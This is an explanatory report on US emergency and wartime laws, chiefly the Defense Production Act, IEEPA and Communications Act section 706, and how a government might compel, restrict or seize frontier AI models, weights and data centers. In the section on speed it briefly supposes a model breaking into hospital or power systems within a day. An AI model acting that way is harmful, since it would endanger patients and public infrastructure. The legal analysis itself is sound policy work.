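# Emergency powers and control over AI in a crisis

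## What are emergency powers, and why do they matter for AI?

An emergency power is a legal power that a government may use only during an unusual threat, or by citing one, such as a war, an epidemic or an attack on the power grid. Nearly every country has some. They let officials act quickly and on their own authority when they would otherwise need a new law or a court's permission. In the United States, several of these powers could be used on the companies that build advanced AI. On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor.

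The speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the National Emergencies Act (NEA) leaves the formal declaration to the president. This 1976 statute governs how a national emergency begins, continues and ends. A few statutes take effect when either Congress or the president declares an emergency, but a single senator cannot declare one, and no vote followed the speech.

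Sanders based his case for an emergency on the possible loss of millions of jobs and the threat to human survival. His prepared remarks cited warnings of human extinction from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026). *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Sanders proposed a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The bill had sat in the Senate Commerce Committee since September, and he plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers.

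Sanders used the word "emergency" to get Congress to pass a law, whereas a declaration under the NEA lets the president act without waiting for Congress. The current president, Donald Trump, has shown little sign of wanting to declare one for AI. In September 2026 he described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and blamed efforts to limit the technology on a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also said that existing law already allowed the government to rein in AI threats. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that claim alongside a warning from experts that nobody has tried these legal tools on frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time.

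### Where the powers come from

The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Goitein writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that modern presidents have claimed implied ones anyway, and that the Supreme Court has offered little guidance on whether they exist or how far they extend. The Court has been clearer that Congress, acting within its own powers, may constrain the president's constitutional powers. In 1952 the Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. That ruling would count against a president who tried to take over an AI company on a constitutional claim alone. But the president could still do a lot before a court ruled on the claim. Goitein's examples of what presidents did while asserting sweeping wartime powers include the internment of more than 100,000 Japanese Americans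 in the Second World War and warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Most emergency powers come from statutes that Congress passed in advance. Many of these powers can be used only after the president declares a national emergency. The Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law and policy organization, keeps the standard list, and Goitein, who helped compile it, put the count at 137 provisions in late 2025. Michigan Public (2025), a public radio station, put the Center's list at 150. The larger number probably includes powers that become available only when Congress declares the emergency, which would leave 137 for a president acting alone.

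These powers cover subjects from military deployment to agriculture. Goitein is most alarmed by those that would let a president shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, or control domestic transportation. Some provisions set further conditions, but *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) finds that nearly 100 have no meaningful precondition except the declaration. One of them waives limits on the president's power to direct investment in domestic industry. Trump made it available in 2025 by declaring an energy emergency, and Diamond says a court reviewing its use would arguably have no legal standard left to apply.

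Other statutes need no declaration, including the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to send federal troops into American cities, and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. Goitein counts both as emergency powers because they give extraordinary authority for extraordinary circumstances. The statute of this kind that matters most for AI is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. To make companies put government contracts first, the president need only deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have used the Act as a whole for vaccines and munitions, but also for clean energy and mining. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would tie the priority power to a declared national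 emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Congress had still not passed the bill as the Act neared its expiry, which Phillips put in December 2026.

### How a president declares an emergency

The president declares a national emergency by signing a proclamation or an executive order stating that one exists. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one. The U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President* requires the declaration to be sent immediately to Congress and published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but Congress does not have to approve it.

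At this point the president still has no new power. Another section, the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by Executive order*, bars officials from using any emergency statute until the president has named it. The president can do this in the declaration or in later executive orders, which also go to Congress and the Federal Register. Judges and legislators then have a specific law to check the government's conduct against. But because the president can name more laws later, an emergency that starts narrow can widen without a new declaration.

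A declaration of emergency doesn't have to contain much. George W. Bush's proclamation of 14 September 2001 was a few short paragraphs long. It dated the emergency from the attacks of 11 September and named nine sections of law on the armed forces and the Coast Guard, including one for calling up reservists. Trump's COVID-19 proclamation of March 2020 had a narrower legal effect. It invoked one section of the Social Security Act so that health officials could waive certain rules of Medicare and other programs.

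A president can declare an emergency before a disaster happens. In May 2020 Trump declared one over foreign-made equipment for the electric grid, saying that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the equipment "with potentially catastrophic effects". An AI declaration could use much of the same language. But the grid order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block or regulate dealings with a foreign interest and requires the threat to come at least in substantial part from abroad. An accident in a California data center would not obviously qualify.

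An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. Four presidents renewed the 2001 emergency every year from 2002 to 2024, 23 times in all. The notice can be perfunctory; the 2024 notice contained only one sentence of explanation, which said that the terrorist threat continues. A president can also end an emergency early, as Joe Biden did with Trump's border-wall emergency on taking office in January 2021. Congress can vote to end one too, subject to the president's veto.

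### What there is to control in AI

An order to take control of AI would have to specify what to take. The most compact target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Weights are stored as a computer file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Troops who occupy a steel mill deprive its owner of the mill, but an agency or a thief who copies the weights leaves the company with a working model.

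Compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run models, is like a mill in that it is large and stays in one place. Training a frontier model ties up many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of people takes many more. The data centers that house these chips draw as much power as a town. If a model runs only in a known set of data centers, an official who wants to stop it can have somebody turn it off there.

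Staff are harder to command, because they can ordinarily resign even if a government takes over their employer. A frontier AI company depends on researchers and engineers who know why one training run failed and another worked, and much of that knowledge is never written down.

Developers also control most access to frontier models. Most people and businesses use these models over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, while the models run on machines that their developers own or rent. The developer sets the terms of use, filters some requests, and can cut off one customer, one country or everybody. A change it makes on its servers reaches all its users almost at once, and so would a change that a government ordered.

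Only a few companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have all of these together, largely because the data centers cost billions of dollars and the chips are scarce. Experienced staff are scarce too, and companies with the strongest models usually keep the weights secret. Some developers, several of them Chinese, instead publish their weights for anyone to download, and a government cannot recall those copies with an emergency order. To control the closed models at the frontier, though, a government would need to serve orders on only a handful of companies, which already make these decisions in private.

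### Four degrees of control

What a government might order falls into four broad degrees, in rising order of how much of the company's decision-making passes to officials.

- Priority access puts the government's work ahead of other customers' on a company's models or chips. The company still decides what to build and still serves everybody else, perhaps more slowly.
- Direction of what is built means that officials tell a company what to train, test or change. They might want a model for defending computer networks, or a version without some of the refusals that the company trained into it.
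- Restriction or shutdown covers orders to stop: no release, no further training, no service to certain users or, at the extreme, no use of the model by anyone.
- Seizure means that the government takes possession of the weights, the data centers or the company itself.

The ranking is rough. A total shutdown could hurt a company far more than a week's seizure of one data center, and real disputes can fall into more than one category. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers an ultimatum involving the DPA that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly voiced ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. An order for access on the government's own terms would combine priority access with some direction of the product.

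Some degrees of control are easier to undo than others. Priority access ends when the order ends. A company can restart a model after a shutdown, although some customers will have left. Copying the weights is harder to undo, because an agency can keep the file after it returns the building, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had deleted every copy.

### Speed and its price

Some AI emergencies would leave very little time to respond. Two terabytes cross a ten-gigabit network link in under half an hour, so a government that learned of a theft of frontier weights in progress would have minutes to get the connection cut. A model breaking into hospital or power systems could do serious harm within a day. Congress does not work that fast. Sanders's bill, for example, spent about three months in committee without moving. Even Goitein, a severe critic of how presidents use emergency powers,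 accepts the reason for having them: emergencies are sudden, existing law may not fit, and a two-chamber deliberative body cannot always respond in time. These powers are supposed to fill the gap until the danger passes or Congress can act.

It is less clear how often an AI crisis would require a government to force a company to act. A company can usually switch off its own model faster than an agency can draft an order, and in an obvious disaster it would have strong reason to do so. Emergency powers are most useful when the company refuses or disputes that anything is wrong. They could also help when several rivals need to stop together and none wants to go first.

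The same speed is useful to an official who faces no emergency but wants to avoid a vote. For about four decades this happened less often than one might expect. Outside IEEPA, which presidents have long treated as a routine tool of foreign policy, Goitein counts five national emergency declarations before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. The restraint came from habit, and it ended in 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had repeatedly refused to fund. He said, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Biden later used an emergency power to try to forgive student debt, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan. Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in Biden's four years.

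Diamond found a similar jump in emergency orders outside IEEPA. Trump issued about as many in one year as any predecessor in the comparison did in a whole presidency. The dataset counts orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", so it cannot separate justified emergencies from contrived ones. Goitein and Diamond both oppose the administration's use of emergency powers, and which emergencies count as real is partly a political judgment. Still, Trump's remark about the wall is hard to read as a claim of urgency.

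AI also makes a false emergency more dangerous because it can do work that officials would otherwise need people to do. An official who seizes a steel mill still needs steelworkers, who can strike. But an official who seizes a frontier model and the chips to run it gets analysis, software and hacking that would otherwise require people who can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. For now, the official would also need the company's engineers to keep the system running, so at least some people could still refuse.

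## What could the Defense Production Act force an AI company to do?

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War. The legal survey *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reports that four of the act's original seven titles have lapsed. The three still in force let the president give companies orders (Title I), pay them (Title III), and demand information from them and shield them from antitrust law when they cooperate (Title VII).

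### Title I: orders a company has to take

Title I rests on one section, 50 U.S.C. 4511 (*Priority in contracts and orders*), which grants the president two powers. The priority power lets him put defense contracts first and, to secure that priority, make anyone "he finds to be capable of their performance" accept them. The allocation power lets him decide who gets services, facilities and materials, and how much of them, "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

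Congress added "services" to the act's allocation power only in 1991. Without that word, the power would be hard to apply to a model that customers use over the internet. The priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so the president can't use it to order a researcher to keep working.

The government mostly uses the priority power through rated orders, which a company must fill ahead of other customers' orders. The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods and services and lets other agencies, including the Pentagon, place the orders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) sets two grades of rated order, DO and DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill it. A rated order for an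 AI model could therefore also bind the cloud company that rents out the chips.

A company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one. If it can't deliver by the date given, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. Otherwise it has to accept, with a few exceptions that the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lists. It may refuse if:

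- the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment";
- the order is for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform;
- it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
- the buyer is someone other than the US government who already makes the item;
- filling the order would break another Commerce Department order under the Act or related laws.

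All of these exceptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the executive branch can withdraw them in a particular case. The company normally has 10 or 15 working days to answer, but for emergency preparedness orders the deadline can be as short as six hours if a disaster has already happened, or twelve hours if one is imminent.

Anyone who willfully disobeys an order under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. Congress has not changed those maximums since 1950. The prison term would concern a frontier AI company's executives far more than the fine, which is negligible for a company of that size.

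Allocation is rarer and goes further. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the government used it during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. He cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that the government has barely used the power since. Baker thinks its broad language is the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein does count one large recent use, when the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the pandemic.

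Under its own regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* (2026), the Commerce Department may allocate only when rated orders can't meet the defense need or would cause "severe and prolonged disruption" to the supplies that the ordinary economy depends on. It first has to write a plan that covers quantities, dates and the effect on civilians. Then it can order a company to reserve capacity (a set-aside), order it to take or stop an action (a directive), or cap the amount of a resource that goes to a given use (an allotment).

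The statute sets an extra requirement for controlling the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Congress gave this limit its present form in 1953, as the Korean War was ending. Presidents have had little difficulty meeting it. In April 2020 Trump found that meat and poultry qualified, citing among other things that closing one plant could mean the loss of 10 million servings of beef a day. Biden made the same finding in 2022 for the ingredients of infant formula. Advanced AI chips are already scarce, so a president could probably make the finding for them easily.

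### Titles III and VII: money, cooperation and information

Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments, and subsidies, all of which a company can turn down. The government could use them to finance a data center or buy years of computing capacity in advance, and set conditions in the contract.

The president or an agency must first determine that the spending meets the statute's conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch must also notify Congress of loans totaling more than $50 million, and Congress must pass an act before purchases and subsidies exceed that amount. An emergency declaration can lift many of these requirements, as Trump's did in March 2020. The sums could also become much larger. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion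 for 2027 alone.

Title VII contains the definitions and several smaller powers. One of these powers lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements, under which competitors can coordinate without breaking antitrust law. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, wants to use them so that suppliers can "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). In an AI crisis, rival developers might be willing to halt their training runs together but fear an antitrust suit if they agreed privately. A voluntary agreement could remove that fear. The attorney general normally has to approve such an agreement first, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission.

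Section 705, also in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Willful refusal carries the same penalties as under Title I. The government must keep confidential information secret unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense, according to the U.S. Code.

This is the only part of the Act that the government has formally used on AI developers. In October 2023, Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were building or intended to build "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could threaten national security. The companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The White House said the reports would start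 in late January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Six months later, the department had published almost nothing about what it was asking for.

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists questioned whether the reporting duty was legal. One objection was that the Act concerns production, not restriction, and another was that AI posed no national emergency. Bullock and colleagues call both legally dubious, and the second is especially weak because section 705 doesn't require an emergency. A better objection is that the duty was new. The department had mostly used section 705 for surveys of particular industries (its previous one on AI dates from 1994), whereas Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". That looks more like regulating an industry than surveying it. Nobody had sued by July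 2024, and Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Rozenshtein argues that this precedent helps both the government and AI companies. A company would now struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But a duty to report is much weaker than a duty to follow government orders, and Republicans called even the reporting duty "overreach".

### How "national defense" came to include baby formula

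The president's powers under the Act depend on the meaning of "national defense", and Congress has broadened its definition several times. At first the government used the Act only for purposes directly related to defense production. Congress has sometimes narrowed the Act, as in 1953, when it ended most control over civilian goods and removed provisions on meat. In 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, Congress added a power to direct materials toward domestic energy supply. That power survives even if the rest of the Act expires, unless Congress expressly ends it. Congress added homeland security to the definition in 2009, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

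The definition now also covers energy production, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. An AI-run attack on the power grid would clearly fit. Mass unemployment caused by AI, one of Sanders's two grounds for an emergency, would be harder to fit, though a government lawyer could cite the phrase "national economic security".

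Energy spending shows how broadly the phrase is now applied. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the Trump administration is spending a $1 billion fund that Republicans set aside in 2025. The Energy Department has announced up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Local Republican congressmen who faced serious challengers were present when the department announced the pipeline and power-line money in October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

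In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Some members of Congress made similar complaints about Biden's spending on clean energy.

Defenders answer that modern defense depends on ordinary industry, and that the Act is central to keeping enough of it at home. In his formal finding on natural gas, Trump called sufficient capacity critical to US defense operations and to allies' energy security. Congress also included energy in the Act's definition of national defense. This argument is stronger for transformers, which military bases also need, than for a coal terminal in Oakland.

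Most of these disputes have been about money, and a company that receives a subsidy has no reason to sue. The broadest readings of "national defense" have therefore developed largely where companies had little reason to challenge them, but an AI company under a Title I order would have strong reason to do so.

### Five demands on one company

Suppose someone is using AI to hack hospitals and power companies, and the government asks a frontier AI developer for help. The company runs its model in its own data centers, sells access over the internet, and has never shared the weights. Its terms of use forbid mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it has trained the model to refuse certain requests.

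The government first asks for priority access, which would put its requests at the front of the queue. It would almost certainly win, because the priority power covers this almost word for word, the company already sells the service, and agencies routinely use rated orders to buy software and IT services. The company's remaining protections are modest. It gets its usual price, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) a buyer can't use a rated order to get more of something than it needs, or to get it sooner than it needs it.

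The government could next demand the same model without the terms of use. Rozenshtein thinks this was probably the demand behind Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Act on Anthropic in February 2026. The government would say that the product is the same because only the contract has changed, not the model's weights or abilities. It could also point to the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks fit. The company would reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted service. It could add that the buyer is refusing its regular terms of sale, which is a listed ground for rejecting a rated order.

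According to Rozenshtein, Charlie Bullock, lead author of the 2024 survey, said neither side should expect "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thinks the broad allocation language somewhat favors the government. The Commerce Department's own rules help the company a little. They reserve allocation for cases in which rated orders can't secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy, and a dispute over terms is not obviously a shortage. They also forbid a company to change its terms when it receives an allocation order, which seems to assume that its existing terms still apply. The company's best arguments on this demand therefore rest partly on the department's rules, but the department can override the grounds for rejecting a rated order and rewrite its allocation rules.

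If the attacks get worse and the government wants most of the company's compute, a rated order would probably not be enough. A company may refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use, and its training clusters may qualify. It cannot refuse an allocation order on that ground. The statute covers "facilities" and "services", and a directive can "divert the use" of either from one purpose to another. The nearest precedent is the rationing of metals in the Korean War.

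The company's best argument against an allocation order is that it is unfair. The rules require the burden to fall equitably on suppliers, and nobody should have to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that took most of one developer's chips and none of its rivals' would look like a plain violation. The government would have a strong case if it took a third from every large developer, with a start date and an end date. It might also need the scarcity findings if it tried to control who gets computing power across the whole civilian market. Whether it would need them is arguable, because the statute requires those findings for a "material" and computing time is usually sold as a service.

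The same power might let the government shut something down, because a directive can tell a company to "stop or reduce production of an item". Such a directive makes most sense when stopping one product frees capacity for another. An order to halt a dangerous training run and leave the chips idle would be harder to justify as an allocation. Even so, Bullock and colleagues thought in 2024 that the government was "reasonably likely" to use Title I in overseeing frontier AI, and they listed licensing the creation and release of models among the possible uses of Title I.

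The fourth demand is for a retrained model without the safety limits, which doesn't exist yet. The government would rely on the phrase about anyone "capable" of performing a contract, and on the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security both think the government can use the Act to make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees. He writes that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The company also has support from the default rule that it can refuse to perform a service it doesn't already perform, and from the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept a claim of vast power.

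Rozenshtein compares this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, which helps courts fill procedural gaps but does not itself create a power to compel production. The DPA does, so the government would have a stronger legal case. A court might still be unwilling to make a company build something that goes against the design of its product.

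The company could also object on free speech grounds. If choosing how a model should respond is an editorial judgment, an order to remove the model's limits forces the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends, and scholars disagree about whether it covers training a model. The argument would probably work better for limits that express a moral position, such as a refusal to help with mass surveillance, than for a filter that blocks malware. On the whole, the government's case for forced retraining is weak. It would be stronger if the company already sold a less restricted version to selected customers, because the company could no longer say that it doesn't supply one.

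Finally, the government asks for the weights. This demand is in one respect easier to defend than the last one, because the weights already exist and nobody has to build or express anything. The regulations also define an "item" broadly enough to include "technical information". But this company has never supplied its weights to anyone and made them for its own use, so two of the listed grounds for rejecting a rated order seem to apply.

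An allocation order would avoid those grounds but face two other problems. First, the rules require every such order to have an end date, and a copied file doesn't expire. Second, the 1950 Act had a separate title, Title II, that let the government requisition property, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. If allocation already included the power to take and keep a company's property, Title II would have been largely redundant. The government would have a better chance with a narrower order that required the company to install the model in a secure government data center for a fixed period but let the company keep control of the file.

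Few companies would want to test in court what the Act allows. Refusing an order risks prosecution, so Bullock expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. By then, an agency might already have copied the model's weights. The government may not even need to issue an order. Baker observes that the availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation, and Rozenshtein suspects that the uncertainty may be the point of a threat. A general counsel who has six hours to answer and must rely on largely untested law has good reason to negotiate.

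## Which other US emergency and wartime laws reach AI?

If a president found the DPA too weak, or Congress had let it expire, the president could turn to several other laws, all still in force. Congress wrote most of them with foreign bank accounts, radio stations or munitions plants in mind, so they cover AI only in part.

### IEEPA: foreign customers and foreign money

Presidents use IEEPA more than any other emergency law. Bullock and colleagues cite a count in which it was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared under the NEA. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* also requires the foreign threat to be "unusual and extraordinary", and the president may use the Act's powers only to deal with the threat for which he declared the emergency.

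The target must also have a foreign link. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets the president "direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" the use or transfer of property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it. If the emergency concerns Chinese hacking, the law would easily cover a Chinese company that rents American chips to train a hacking model.

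The government can base a new measure on an emergency declared years earlier. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make US cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report deals that could let those customers train powerful models for hacking. The rule relied on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Bullock and colleagues think a president might also be able to make American developers pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad, if courts read the Act's exceptions narrowly.

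Several frontier developers have raised money from Gulf state funds, and a government lawyer could cite the words "any interest" to argue that such a stake brings the whole company under the Act. That argument is weak, because a shareholder doesn't ordinarily own a company's property and the threat would still have to come from abroad. But the president may also block property during an investigation, so he could freeze a company's assets before anyone had settled the question.

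Companies have good reason to obey an IEEPA order. A violation can bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Act also shields from liability anyone who follows an order in good faith, so a cloud provider that cut off a foreign customer on the president's instructions would not owe that customer damages.

The biggest obstacle to using IEEPA on AI is its exception for "informational materials", known as the Berman Amendment. The president may not use the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The listed examples include publications, films, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

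Whether the exception protects model weights is unsettled. The sanctions rules protect only preexisting materials, and a file of weights is information that exists before anyone exports it. But no human can read the file. In discussing free speech and export controls, Bullock and colleagues point out that weights tell a computer what to do and communicate nothing to a person. Anyone can read a model's answers, but they may not count as preexisting because they don't exist until a customer asks a question. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the company Legion Legaltech has already argued in court that the exception covers Anthropic's Fable model.

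Even if weights qualify, the exception leaves out some materials that the government controls for export to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. Congress defined these materials by citing two sections of export law that it repealed in 2018, so it is also unclear which materials are left out today.

Cloud access is easier to restrict. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, and IEEPA's separate exception for personal communications doesn't protect paid subscriptions, because it applies only when nothing of value changes hands. Cutting off users in one sanctioned country would be fairly ordinary, but cutting off every foreigner would be much more doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis for that than export-control law, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic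 models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models worldwide for 18 days, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off users in the US.

IEEPA is a weak basis for purely domestic control. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered whether a president could use it to make American companies submit new models for government review. They dismissed the idea in two sentences, as a stretched reading that courts would probably reject. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs makes their prediction more plausible. A company could also challenge the requirement on free speech and administrative law grounds, two of the grounds for lawsuits that *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines in its study of limits on dangerous models.

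IEEPA also lets the president confiscate property outright, a power Congress added in 2001. The president may use it only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and only on the property of foreigners who he determines took part in the hostilities or attack or helped with them. It would therefore not let a president take an American company's model weights. George W. Bush used the power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds held in the United States.

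### Section 706: radio stations and networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to allowing seizure. After proclaiming that there is a "state or threat of war" involving the United States, the president may close any facility for wire communication, have its equipment removed, or let a government department use or control the facility. The power ends six months after the war or threat does, or on an earlier date set by both chambers of Congress.

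The version of the law on govinfo also contains a power over radio stations and certain devices. This power is easier to invoke, since a "state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency" is enough. The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce complains in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) that the Act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency".

A president appears to have invoked the radio power at least once, although Joyce writes that no president has ever invoked these war powers, and Bullock and colleagues wrote the same about the radio power. The notes to the U.S. Code list an executive order of 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, on the "use and control of radio stations". Truman revoked it in 1947. A Justice Department opinion on an earlier version of the section had concluded that the president could take over the country's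 radio stations or stop them from sending messages that harmed national security.

Opderbeck's *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* begins the history of presidential power over wire and radio systems with the Radio Act of 1912 and the First World War. Congress added the current wire power in January 1942, after a congressional committee report noted that the president's authority to take over those systems in the previous war had lapsed.

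The radio power would be hard to apply to a data center. The president may close a device that isn't a radio station only if it can emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Bullock and colleagues argue that many modern computers technically qualify, although servers that send their data through optical fiber may not. They still rate the power as unlikely to be used on AI. When Congress revised the provision in 1951, it was worried about facilities that might help an enemy navigate, and AI chips don't fit that description well.

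The wire power fits better, though it requires a war or the threat of one. The Communications Act defines wire communication as transmission "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", including the facilities and services incidental to that transmission. This should cover the fiber-optic links between a data center and its customers. A president could order those links closed, so that nobody could reach the model even though it was still running.

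Stopping a training run this way would be harder to justify. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data over cables, so a government lawyer could argue that the whole building is a wire facility. But nobody uses those cables to communicate with anyone else. A court might accept the government's argument if it read the definition literally, but probably would not if it considered what Congress meant in 1942.

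During a war, the president may also order carriers, such as telephone companies, to give priority to communications he considers essential. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law relays a warning from a law journal article that a government could use this power to slow hostile platforms or the data centers behind them. Only carriers have to obey such an order, so it would affect an AI company through its network provider.

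Section 706 requires the government to pay owners just compensation when it uses or controls their facilities. An owner who rejects the president's figure gets 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. The section does not require compensation when the president only closes a facility. A bill to change that, summarized by Rep. Eshoo's office in *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, would have required the government to compensate both providers and their customers for a shutdown.

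### Taking over a plant

Two statutes let the president seize a plant whose owner has refused a government order. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the law behind the military draft, requires neither a war nor an emergency declaration. Once the president determines that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, the government can place an order with anyone whose plant, mine or other facility can produce them. If the owner refuses to fill the order or give it precedence, the president may immediately take possession of the facility and run it, and the government must pay fair compensation. Refusal is also punishable by up to three years in prison.

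In the 1952 steel case, the Supreme Court cited section 18 and the DPA's old Title II as laws that allowed seizure under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions. Unlike Title II, section 18 is still law.

Section 18 would be hard to use on an AI company because it covers articles and materials but, unlike the DPA, not services such as access to a model over the internet. A copy of the weights for a military data center looks more like an article, so the government would have a stronger case if it ordered one and the company refused. Even then, the president could take a facility only to produce what the government had ordered, not to run the company's whole business or close it.

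The industrial mobilization section of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president, acting through the defense secretary, order products from a manufacturer and, if the manufacturer refuses, take over its plant for a fair rental. The plant must be equipped to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or be easy to convert to making them. Software for planning air strikes might count as a necessary supply, but it would be hard to argue that a data center is a manufacturing plant.

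### Keeping secrets and guarding the labs

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defense agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. In wartime, an order lasts until a year after hostilities end, and during a national emergency, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Disclosing the invention can bring up to two years in prison. The applicant can claim compensation for damage caused by the secrecy.

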